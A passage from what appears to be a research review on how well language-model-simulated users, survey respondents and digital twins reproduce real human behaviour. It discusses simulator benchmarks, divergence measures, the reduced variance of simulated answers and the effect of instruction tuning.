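Seshadri and colleagues' figures on difficulty need more careful interpretation. Before recruiting anyone, they ran each task five times with a simulated user, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. On tasks where no simulated run had succeeded, the assistant succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with 39.0%. They conclude that simulations underestimate assistants on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones.

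Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), which would put it in the hardest group. In that group, any human success counts as an underestimate by the simulator. Selecting tasks this way therefore exaggerates the errors at both ends of the scale, and probably some in between.

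The comparison between groups of people is more reliable, because everyone drew tasks from the same 18. The assistant's success rate with simulated users averages 50% over the six levels by construction. The rate was 50.6% with American speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average. It was 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, so the simulation overestimated success with this group by about eleven points. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the two rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between the countries were small and not statistically significant.

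An assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Telling simulated users to be less polite narrowed the gap between them and real users for the groups they had represented worst.

### Users with errands of their own

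Mehri and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, rather than scripted participants. They took 5,000 in which the user wanted working code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals.

They then had an LLM describe the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings, such as how the user made requests, supplied background and reacted to answers. A second model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and a clustering program sorted real and simulated users together into 500 groups. If simulated users behave like real ones, each group should contain the same share of the simulated users as of the real ones. To check the groups, 15 volunteers saw sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another,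 and picked the odd one out correctly 86.7% of the time.

A simulator can go wrong by missing something that people do or by adding something that they don't. Two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence separate these faults. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in group $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated users, then

$$\text{forward} = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \text{backward} = \sum_c Q(c)\,\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}.$$

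In an invented example, 49% of real users are terse, 49% are detailed and 2% are effusive. A simulator that produces 2% terse, 96% detailed and 2% effusive users leaves out nearly all the terse ones. Its forward divergence is 1.24 and its backward divergence is 0.58. Another simulator produces 33%, 33% and 34%, which keeps the common types but includes far too many effusive users. Its forward divergence is 0.33 and its backward divergence is 0.70. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error in one number.

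As a baseline for that number, Mehri and colleagues compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, and got 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, HumanLM-opinion and GPT-5.4, scored between 0.246 and 0.248, almost nine times as high. The gap was wider on writing, where UserLM-8b scored 0.411 and the next best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.466. UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test. Forward and backward divergence were about equal for most models, so simulators both missed real behaviour and produced behaviour that real users didn't show. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse, businesslike users who give orders, and produced too many who greet, thank and praise the assistant.

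Simulators did better under some headings than in these totals. They came relatively close to people in how they made requests and gave background, the headings that cover underspecified requests and gradual disclosure. The gaps were larger in style and in what each message does in the conversation, such as informing, asking or agreeing.

Some of the gap may also come from the difference in assistants. The real users had been talking to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5, a newer model from Alibaba, and people would presumably behave somewhat differently with a different assistant. The comparison between real users involves no change of assistant, so it is a slightly unfair standard for the simulated ones.

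Mixing simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues picked Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each coding conversation, the divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.226, about 9% of the way to the real-user figure. Mixing models with similar habits gave worse results than using the better model alone. Many simulators have similar habits, and *Wrong Together* (2026) warns that models may agree because they share an error.

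The two large studies rank simulators differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the best in the WildChat comparison but well down the list on tau-bench. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, matches Gemini on coding but has an index of 46.9 on tau-bench, the lowest of all 31 simulators. The tasks differ, since a tau-bench customer has to keep track of exact order numbers and conditions, while a WildChat user only needs a general aim. A simulator's score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do in another.

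Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, also started from real chats, using 1,000 in 16 subject areas from health to songwriting. They gave each simulator only a short statement of the task, such as creating a CV for an accounts assistant, so it had to make up the rest. Real users typed about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that ran on ordinary chatbot models typed between 309 and 2,102. These simulators praised the assistant much more and told it more about their relationships, past and plans. They also asked for different kinds of help. Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or change a document, whereas GPT-4o-mini, playing the same applicants, asked for advice on how to do it.

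Liu and colleagues call what simulated users lack "communication frictions", meaning typing errors, missing context, complaints and other things that make a conversation harder for the assistant. However, GPT-5.2, when told only that it was a human user, made slightly more language errors than real users, as counted by an automatic grammar checker.

Giving the simulated user a fuller description increased oversharing. Liu and colleagues tested each chatbot model both as a generic "human user" and with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult who has just learned that they have type 2 diabetes. With the persona, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words per conversation, up from 659. Its score for how far the personal facts it revealed departed from the real pattern, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from 58.0 to 91.5. The other two models changed in the same direction. The models seem to mention details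 because they are in the description, whereas real people with diabetes often ask their question without saying that they have it.

### Do newer and better-trained simulators behave differently?

In tests with models from 2026, simulated users' messages were also too tidy. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated conversations for 2,000 goals, checked by three programs that estimate whether a real person wrote the messages. A conversation passed if any of the three put the probability of a human author at 50% or higher. Only 10.2% of the conversations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol passed, the best result for an ordinary assistant model. It conveyed its goals accurately, but in polished and exhaustive messages. Earlier simulators that researchers had trained on real messages sounded more natural but often failed to convey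 the whole goal. Gul and colleagues trained their own model to do both, and 71.8% of its conversations passed.

Newer models do not all have the same faults. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines how users respond when an assistant challenges an opinion they have just expressed. Real users push back more after a challenge. The study's main GPT simulator barely changed its behaviour and tended to repeat its request, but a second GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

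The main simulator disagreed mostly when the assistant was wrong, whether or not the assistant had contradicted it. It even corrected the mistaken opinion it was supposed to hold. A model playing an ill-informed user still has its own knowledge, and here that knowledge affected its replies. A prompt that limited what the simulated user knew restored the human pattern, a more encouraging result for prompting than the one from tau-bench. Showing the simulator examples from real users did not help.

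Published measures of simulator quality can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator that ran on another GPT-5.6 model and checked which measures detected them. One fault was front-loading, in which the user states at the outset requirements that would otherwise emerge later. Another made the user approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures caught five or six of the ten faults, and the set from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none. Zhou and colleagues had to adapt these measures to a different kind of work, the building of apps, games and documents, so the failure does not refute the tau-bench results. But a good score on the User-Sim Index does not prove that a simulator behaves well. The team's own measures caught all ten faults, though choosing the faults themselves gave them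 an advantage. When they applied these measures to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on every level.

People often can't tell real and simulated users apart. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports a blind test of 64 transcripts in which raters identified real and simulated users correctly 51.6% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. But only 16 of the transcripts came from real users, and the researchers had matched the number of turns and tidied the formatting, which removed some of the differences that other studies use to tell the two apart.

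For *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), Veyret, Brabant and colleagues at the research arm of the telecoms company Orange trained several small models on almost 88,000 technical-support chats between customers and staff. Human raters found the best of these, a version of Qwen2.5, nearly as realistic as the real chats, and ranked GPT-4o-mini last. But a program trained to tell real chats from simulated ones was right about whole conversations 97.7% of the time with Qwen2.5 and 100% with GPT-4o-mini, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Single customer messages were harder to classify, and with another of the small models the program was right only 63.6% of the time. The software probably picks up patterns across many conversations that a person reading one at a time does not notice. In this test, though, each model also played the support worker, so some of the clues may have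 come from that side.

Veyret and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the conversations, and it gave real customers lower marks for coherence than most of the simulated ones (4.52, against 4.82 for Qwen2.5 and 4.98 for GPT-4o-mini itself). It also graded how closely each customer matched a written description of their problem and personality. Real customers scored 4.15 and GPT-4o-mini scored 4.82, even though an LLM had written the descriptions from the real customers' chats. A developer who chose simulators by these grades would favour ones that are more coherent than real customers and match their descriptions more closely.

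### When people stop answering questions

Vague requests cause less trouble if the assistant asks questions and the user answers them, but real users decide for themselves how many they will put up with. The photograph experiment by Pranav and colleagues shows how this decision can depart from a programmed one. They took complete descriptions of photographs, removed some of the details, and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user who had the full description. One version of the simulated user answered everything. The other had limited patience. If the assistant could ask up to $B$ questions, the probability that the user would answer no more than $b$ of them was

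$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

With ten questions available, the simulated user had a 35% chance of stopping after five or fewer. The program chose the stopping point at random before the conversation began, so neither the quality of the questions nor the amount of information still missing could affect it.

In the experiment with people, the assistant asked up to 15 questions, and participants could stop whenever they chose. Each participant did three rounds with the original assistant and three with a version trained with the simulated user that answered everything. People answered 4.90 questions per round from the original assistant and 2.81 from the trained one, although the trained one produced images closer to the photograph. Pranav and colleagues suspect that people stop when they feel they have got the important things across and carry on while something important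 is missing, a judgement the programmed user did not make.

People may also have stopped sooner because each question took more effort, or because one long answer had covered several points. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and drew answers about 17 words longer, and its conversations contained more words in total (267 against 195). The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but in all of them the person is responding to the conversation, which the formula does not take into account.

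The experiment also counts in favour of simulated users, because training on one with unlimited patience, which no real person has, still produced an assistant that worked better for real people. Adding the programmed impatience did not help. When tested with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the missing details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. Apparently, the simulated user only had to know the answers to teach an assistant which questions to ask.

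The participants, like those in the tau-bench study, had a fixed target. The photograph stayed on the screen while they answered, so a question could remind them of a detail they had left out but could not change what they wanted.

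## Do simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do?

The studies of shoppers and chatbot users mostly compared averages, such as the number of clicks per session or the share of polite messages. A simulation can match an average even if its simulated people are nearly identical. Suppose half of all customers love a new kettle and half hate it. A thousand simulated customers who all find it acceptable would have the right average opinion, but a company relying on them would not learn that half its customers hate it.

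Surveys are the easiest way to check whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, because researchers can give the same questionnaire to many people and to a simulated copy of each.

### Three measures

The standard deviation (SD) is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average answer. Dividing the SD of the simulated answers by the SD of the human ones gives the ratio of standard deviations,

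$$R = \frac{\text{SD}_{\text{simulated}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{human}}}.$$

At $R = 1$ the simulated people vary as much as the real ones, and at $R = 0$ they all give the same answer. Because $R$ is a ratio of SDs and variance is the square of the SD, a simulation with $R = 0.5$ keeps 25% of the human variance. A claim that a simulation "keeps 24% of the spread" could mean $R = 0.24$ if it refers to the SD, or $R \approx 0.49$ if it refers to variance.

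The SD only makes sense for numerical answers. For a choice among named options, such as parties or policies, researchers can use the variation ratio, $1 - p_m$, where $p_m$ is the share of people who choose the most common option. If 60% of a group prefer one policy, its variation ratio is 0.4.

The correlation across people measures whether digital twins differ from one another in the same pattern as the people they simulate. For one question, the researcher pairs each person's answer with their twin's answer. The correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and 0 if the two sets of answers have no linear relation.

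A simulation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If five people answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their twins answer 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, the mean is right and the correlation is perfect, but $R$ is only 0.25. If the twins instead gave the five real answers in shuffled order, the mean and SD would be exactly right, but the correlation would be zero on average. A company could use the first set of twins to find its most interested customers, and the second to see how much opinions vary.

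### GPT-5.4 in Singapore

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 Singapore respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They described each person to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 14 attributes, such as age, religion and job, and had the model answer as that person 30 times. Of the 27 questions, eight were about the effects of immigration and 19 asked how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

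The team tried two methods, one that spread the questions over many prompts and one that put the whole questionnaire into a single prompt. These are some results of the single-prompt method:

| Is it justifiable? | Mean, people | Mean, simulated | SD, people | SD, simulated | Ratio of SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Prostitution | 2.73 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
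| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 | 0.66 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.24 | 2.86 | 1.18 | 0.41 |
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The simulated average for euthanasia is almost exactly right. But the real answers had an SD of 3.17 on a ten-point scale, so many Singaporeans chose numbers near the two ends, whereas most of their simulated copies must have answered between 3 and 5. The model reproduced disagreement best on homosexuality, which Lam and colleagues attribute to its recognising that the issue is morally contested in Singapore.

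The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on all 27 questions. The ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one averaged 0.24 with many prompts and 0.23 with one. Lam and colleagues sometimes call this ratio the share of variance retained, but they calculated it from standard deviations. On a question with a ratio of 0.24, the simulated answers have only about 6% of the variance of the real ones.

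The simulated SD was 0.00 on eight questions. For instance, the simulated Singaporeans agreed that theft, bribery and terrorism are never justifiable. Real respondents came close to agreeing too, so the missing variation hardly matters for studying average moral views, though it would matter for studying what kind of person excuses a theft.

The simulated people also combined opinions differently from real respondents. Cramér's V measures how strongly the answer to one question predicts the answer to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It was 0.40 between the questions on casual sex and fornication among real respondents and 0.88 among the simulated ones in the single-prompt sample, so simulated people who accepted one nearly always accepted the other. Links between the simulated people's views on immigration were, on average, weaker than among real respondents.

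Some of the spread in people's answers comes from errors rather than real disagreement, as when they tick the wrong box, misread a question or answer carelessly. A simulation that removed only this noise would have a smaller SD and might give a better picture of what people think. But noise cannot explain a ratio of 0.24, because it would then have to make up about 94% of the variance in people's answers, which would make them nearly useless as a measure of what people think.

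Lam and colleagues point out that studies of earlier models also found too little variety, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and stronger models have been released since.

### Disagreement within a group

If $Y$ is a person's answer and $B$ the description given to the model, the variance in a population has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid B]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid B)\big].$$

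Some of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between the average answers of groups, such as young Buddhists and old Christians. The rest comes from disagreement among people who fit the same description. A simulated sample has to reproduce both.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked at disagreement within groups. They took two questions, on abortion law and on policy towards unauthorised immigrants, from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They sorted almost 6,500 respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and described each group to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They obtained the probability that each model assigned to each option instead of collecting many answers. These probabilities do not depend on the temperature setting.

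They then counted the groups in which more than 95% of members gave the same answer (a variation ratio below 0.05). On abortion, 40% of the real groups agreed this closely, compared with 80% of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama model. On immigration, 30% of the real groups did, compared with close to 100% of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

The figures for people overstate how united the real groups are because many of the groups are very small. The 395 groups average about 16 respondents, and a group with only one is unanimous by definition. In the study, the chance that two randomly chosen answers from the same group matched on abortion was 70% when every group counted equally, but 44% when larger groups counted for more. The true gap between real and simulated groups is therefore probably wider than the counts suggest.

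The smallest Llama model was the exception. On abortion, only 30% of its groups were nearly unanimous, a smaller share than among people. It was also the least accurate model on that question, so its variety is not evidence that it reproduced who disagreed with whom. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, but the full range of variation ratios also shows less disagreement in the models than in people.

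### Digital twins built from 500 answers

A description made of four or even 14 attributes leaves out most of what makes a person distinctive. Digital twins should do better. The largest test of them is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), also published as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1, with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in the prompt. The test consists of 19 studies, all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their questions and methods before they collected data. The studies cover 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. They involved 1,784 people, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, Scimex's news release on the paper's appearance in *Science Advances*.

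For each outcome the team measured accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance between a person's answer and the twin's}}{\text{length of the scale}}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, which is six points long, an average miss of 1.5 points gives an accuracy of 0.75. The team also measured the correlation across people. To see what the 500 answers contributed, they repeated the simulation with less information:

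| What the model was told | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | – |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, not far below the 0.817 scored by people who answered the same questions twice in an earlier test. But a model given no information about the person did almost as well as the twins, and the difference between full twins and purely demographic ones was not statistically significant. This measure rewards safe guesses. If people's answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale, a program that always picks the middle scores 0.75, even though its answers never vary.

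The 500 answers helped, but only a little. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. The model given no information about individuals reached 0.080, probably because many studies showed different versions of a question to different people and each twin got the same version as its person, so some agreement came from the question alone.

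The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 146 of them. Giving the twins more personal information increased the spread, but not to the human level. The most striking case was a question about how far the respondent's father went in school, where almost all the twins answered that he had finished high school and gone no further.

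The twins' weak predictions are partly due to the difficulty of the task. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, to predict each outcome from the same 500 answers. Unlike the twins, it could also learn from other people's answers to the question being predicted. It needed data from about 180 people to match the twins, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650. This gives little reason to expect twins to get much above 0.3 from questionnaire data, and reaching 0.2 without seeing any human answers to the new question is a real achievement. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, did not significantly improve on GPT-4.1.

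The most favourable result for twins comes from Park and colleagues, who built them from interview transcripts. Peng and colleagues cite these twins' normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey as 85%. This is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked the same questions again. People matched themselves 79.5% of the time, so the twins must have given the same answer as the real person roughly two times in three.

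Peng and colleagues have two reservations about this result. The questions came from a well-known survey that may have been in the model's training data. Park and colleagues also calculated each correlation across one person's answers to many questions, rather than across many people's answers to one question. A correlation calculated this way can be high even when the twin has no information about its person. Nearly everyone thinks worse of theft than of divorce, for example, so if a twin answers like an average person, its answers will rise and fall with anyone's from question to question.

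### Too sensible

The twins also differed from people in a consistent direction, knowing more and reasoning better, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They gave nearly perfect answers to factual questions about business fees and surcharges, and understood recommendation algorithms better than their human counterparts did. In a test of how managers handle numbers, they chose the textbook response much more often than people did. These differences appeared even though the prompt had told the model to answer while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

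Ignorance and error account for much of the difference among people. When a thousand people answer a factual question, those who know the answer agree, while the rest give many different answers. If all the simulated people know the answer, that variety disappears.

The twins were not hyper-rational in every way. They fell for one well-known bias that the human participants resisted, as described below. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins trusted other people and technology more than the participants did, which is a difference in attitude rather than reasoning. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a simulated population represents some groups better than others.

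### What a narrow spread does to a result

Suppose that a simulation has exactly the right average, that real and simulated reactions both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that a new advert raises the average by the same number of points in both. Only the spread differs. The table compares a faithful simulation with one that keeps 24% of the variance and one that keeps 24% of the SD, as in Singapore:

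| | Faithful | 24% of variance kept | 24% of SD kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of SDs | 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Share of variance kept | 100% | 24% | 6% |
| Apparent size of an effect of 0.3 SD | 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Participants needed per group | 175 | 42 | 10 |
| A reaction that 10% of people show | 10% | 0.4% | about 1 in 20 million |

Researchers usually express the size of an effect in SDs:

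$$d = \frac{\text{mean with the advert} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{SD}}.$$

A smaller SD makes the same difference in means look larger, so the effect seems to double when the ratio of simulated to human SD is 0.49 and to quadruple when it is 0.24. A researcher who used such a simulation to plan a human experiment would recruit far too few people. An experiment needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD at the usual significance level, but a researcher relying on the narrowest simulation would recruit ten.

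The last row concerns unusual people. The top 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 SDs above the mean. If the simulated SD is 0.49 of the real one, the same point lies $1.28 / 0.49 \approx 2.6$ simulated SDs above the mean, and only 0.4% of simulated people are above it. If 100 out of 1,000 real shoppers are annoyed enough to abandon a long checkout form, about four out of 1,000 simulated shoppers would be. With a ratio of 0.24, there would almost certainly be none.

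The figures are only illustrations, because real answers rarely follow a bell curve exactly and many people chose 1 on the Singapore questions. But when a distribution narrows around its average, rare and strong reactions disappear first, and a company may run a simulation to find out who will complain, quit or misuse a product.

### Judging simulations by effects

Many researchers care less about how opinions are distributed than about what changes them. They want to know whether an advert, a warning label or a new layout makes a difference. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) sets up its comparison this way. For 12 pairs of experimental conditions from Toubia's data set, it compares the effect in people with the effect in their twins. The human effect is

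$$\tau_H = E[Y \mid T = 1] - E[Y \mid T = 0],$$

where $Y$ is the answer and $T$ is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others. The effect in twins has the same form, with the twins' answers in place of people's.

The SD does not appear in this formula, and constant errors don't matter either. If the twins rate every product one point too high both with and without the advert, the extra point cancels out. By this reasoning, a simulation with far too little spread and the wrong average could still predict perfectly which advert works better.

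There is some evidence that twins reproduce the effects found in experiments with real people. Toubia tested twins on 11 classic experiments that compare separate groups of people and five that compare the same people under different conditions, and reports that they reproduced most of the effects. Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, later described the same result as only about half of the effects. They also cite research in which language models reproduced the direction of many published effects but exaggerated their size.

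*From Blueprint to Reality* gives another favourable example. As part of its simulation of older people in China, 20 real and 20 simulated older adults decided whether to sign up for an online care service. Eight scenarios varied how close the neighbours were, whether they usually helped one another, and whether the service was recommended by a trusted health centre or belonged to an unknown company. Across the scenarios, the shares of real and simulated people willing to sign up had a correlation of 0.974. Trust had the strongest effect in both groups, followed by mutual help and then closeness.

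The simulated adults reacted more extremely than the real ones, varied less, and showed all three effects more strongly. The paper attributes this to their lack of noise such as emotion and fatigue, but does not test that explanation. The sample is too small for finer comparisons. Among participants of low social status, gaining trust changed the decision of 33.3% of the real people and 16.7% of the simulated ones. That group had six simulated people and presumably six real ones, so the difference is one person.

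The mega-study is less encouraging, because several of its experiments had clear effects in one group and none in the other:

| Does the effect occur? | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a clearly worse option makes a similar, better one more popular | yes | no |
| People keep a green energy plan if it is the default | yes | no |
| People stay organ donors if it is the default | no | yes |
| Thinking about accuracy makes people share fewer false headlines | no | yes |
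| A digital certificate raises the perceived value of a luxury product | yes | no |
| Adverts aimed at demographic groups seem less fair | yes | yes |

In another of the mega-study's experiments, covered in a later section, the twins responded more strongly than people did to a writing exercise meant to change their mood. Still, someone who used the twins to choose between interventions would have promoted accuracy reminders, which had no effect on the real participants, and dismissed a default that worked.

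Published research may explain part of the pattern. Earlier experiments found that thinking about accuracy reduces the sharing of false political headlines. The twins behaved as those experiments would predict, although this study used entertainment news and the human participants showed no such effect. The influence of defaults on organ donation is also well known, as is the effect of adding a worse option. The twins did not show the latter, so they were not simply reproducing famous findings.

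Peng and colleagues also asked 68 academics, managers and students to predict the effects in five of the experiments after seeing the results for the untreated group. The real effect in people fell within the margin of error of the respondents' average prediction in all five experiments, while the effect in twins did so in only two. A simulation meant to save the cost of an experiment should therefore do better than a short survey of knowledgeable people, which is also cheap.

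A simulation may get the change in average ratings right but the change in behaviour wrong, because the share of people who act also depends on how widely ratings are spread. Suppose that shoppers buy a kettle if their liking for it passes a threshold, and that an advert raises everyone's liking by 0.2 human SDs. If the threshold is near the average, the advert might raise the share of real shoppers who buy from 46% to 54%. In a simulation with an SD 0.24 times the human one, the share would rise from 34% to 66%, because so many simulated shoppers are close to the threshold. If the kettle is a luxury that only 10% of real shoppers would buy, the advert raises that share to 14%, while the simulation shows practically no buyers before or after.

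The argument for judging by effects therefore applies to questions about averages, such as which of two messages people will rate higher, whether a change in wording raises or lowers agreement, or which of several causes is strongest. It holds only if tests with real people have shown the simulation to be reliable for that kind of experiment. It doesn't apply to how many people hold an opinion. In Toubia's data, about 45% of people supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of their twins opposed them. It also doesn't apply to how many people will buy or quit, how large a human experiment should be, or whether a measure that helps most people harms a few. Researchers can sometimes recover these figures by adjusting the simulated results with a sample of real answers, a method that a later section examines.

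## Why does the spread shrink, and can more randomness or fuller descriptions restore it?

Researchers have blamed the lost variety on the text that language models learn from, the rule by which they learn, and the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the loss happens in the assistant training, a researcher can avoid it by using a base model, which has not had that training, but if it comes from the text, every model will share it.

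### Does learning from text favour the average person?

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, attribute what they call the "average persona" to the learning rule. A model learns to give high probability to its training text, where mainstream expressions are frequent and unusual ones are rare, so they argue that training favours mainstream expressions and suppresses unusual ones. In one of their examples, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as human players do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

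They also reviewed 21 published simulations, 14 of which had human data for comparison. All 14 included a comparison of averages, but only nine included one of variance, and seven of those nine showed less variance in the simulation than among people.

The pattern is real, but the learning rule alone does not explain it. Suppose that 70% of the people who write "I'd like a cup of" continue with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". If a model gives "tea" the probability $q$, its average penalty in training is

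$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q).$$

The penalty is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. It rises to 1.39 at $q = 0.99$, where the model almost leaves out the coffee drinkers. The rule therefore pushes the model to reproduce the 30%.

The spread of simulated answers can shrink because people who write little leave few training examples, and a model of limited size learns frequent patterns best. Sampling settings can also narrow the answers. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so if it gives "tea" a 70% probability, it answers "tea" every time.

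*From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (Wang, Tang and He, 2025) argues that the spread shrinks because training data seldom record people's inner states or life histories, so a model reflects what people have in common more than any one person. Someone who was once betrayed may be slow to trust for years, for instance, but few documents connect the two. Motives are even harder to collect, because people hide them or do not know them. The paper offers no measurements, though, and diaries and online forums do contain a great deal about feelings.

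Text seldom records both a person's state and the behaviour that followed. A shop's records don't show that a customer had just finished a night shift, and a post about a dreadful night shift doesn't list what its writer clicked on afterwards. This could explain why a persona expresses tiredness more easily than it acts on it, but it cannot explain why a model's answers become narrower after the model has finished learning from the text.

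### Before and after instruction tuning

That narrowing shows up when researchers compare a base model with the assistants built from it. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey in twelve countries. Each persona was a paragraph of about 60 words on a respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, and three successive stages of Tulu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from it:

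| Stage | Ratio of simulated to human SD | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example requests and replies | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences between replies | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.60 | 50.6% |

The first stage of assistant training halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one point. The later stages hardly changed either.

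However, the base model simulated the respondents poorly. Its answers varied more than people's, and it was right less often than a program that always picks the most common answer to each question (52.6%). Ziaei ran the models at temperature 0, so within a country the answers to a question could differ only because the personas did. The base model apparently reacted too strongly to differences between personas.

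Other evidence also suggests that assistant training shrinks the spread. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the spread of simulated and human answers in four public data sets. In three of them, the median ratio of simulated to human SD was between 0.49 and 0.63. It was 0.99 in the fourth, which holds the original silicon sample, made with GPT-3, a base model. The 0.99 is based on only a few political questions.

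Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separate two tasks that researchers often treat as one. In emulation, the model answers as one person, repeatedly, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. They tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey, for the whole public and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. Their main measure is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human result. In emulation, that share was 25% to 27% for the base models and 37% to 46% for the tuned ones, even though the tuned models ran at a temperature of 1.5.

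Tuned models were generally better at estimation, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had an error of only 14%. Assistant training therefore doesn't erase a model's information about human disagreement, but that information mostly fails to appear when the model answers as one person at a time.

Two findings weaken the case for base models. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would give an error of 27%, about the same as theirs. Base models do beat even spreading in 20 of 21 comparisons on a second measure, which penalises an answer more the further it is from the right place on the scale. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models doubled them. Tuned models thus produce too little disagreement within a group and too much between groups, as a stereotype does.

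*SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are more accurate than tuned models on questions that divide people, but less accurate on questions where people agree. This is partly arithmetic, since base models give more scattered answers, which match divided opinion better than consensus.

Nobody has established how tuning narrows the range of answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model acts as an assistant pretending to be, for example, a Republican, and that the assistant's character limits the portrayal. A simpler possibility is that tuning makes the model's choice of words less random, whichever persona it is playing.

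### An assistant playing a customer

Kang (2026), in the dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, builds a general argument on the first explanation. Much of the reported failure of simulated users, in Kang's view, comes from asking an assistant model to play them, and language models as such are not at fault. A base model has learned from the writing of hundreds of millions of people and keeps a "mixture of voices". If $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the next message and $z$ the writer's identity, beliefs and intentions, then

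$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

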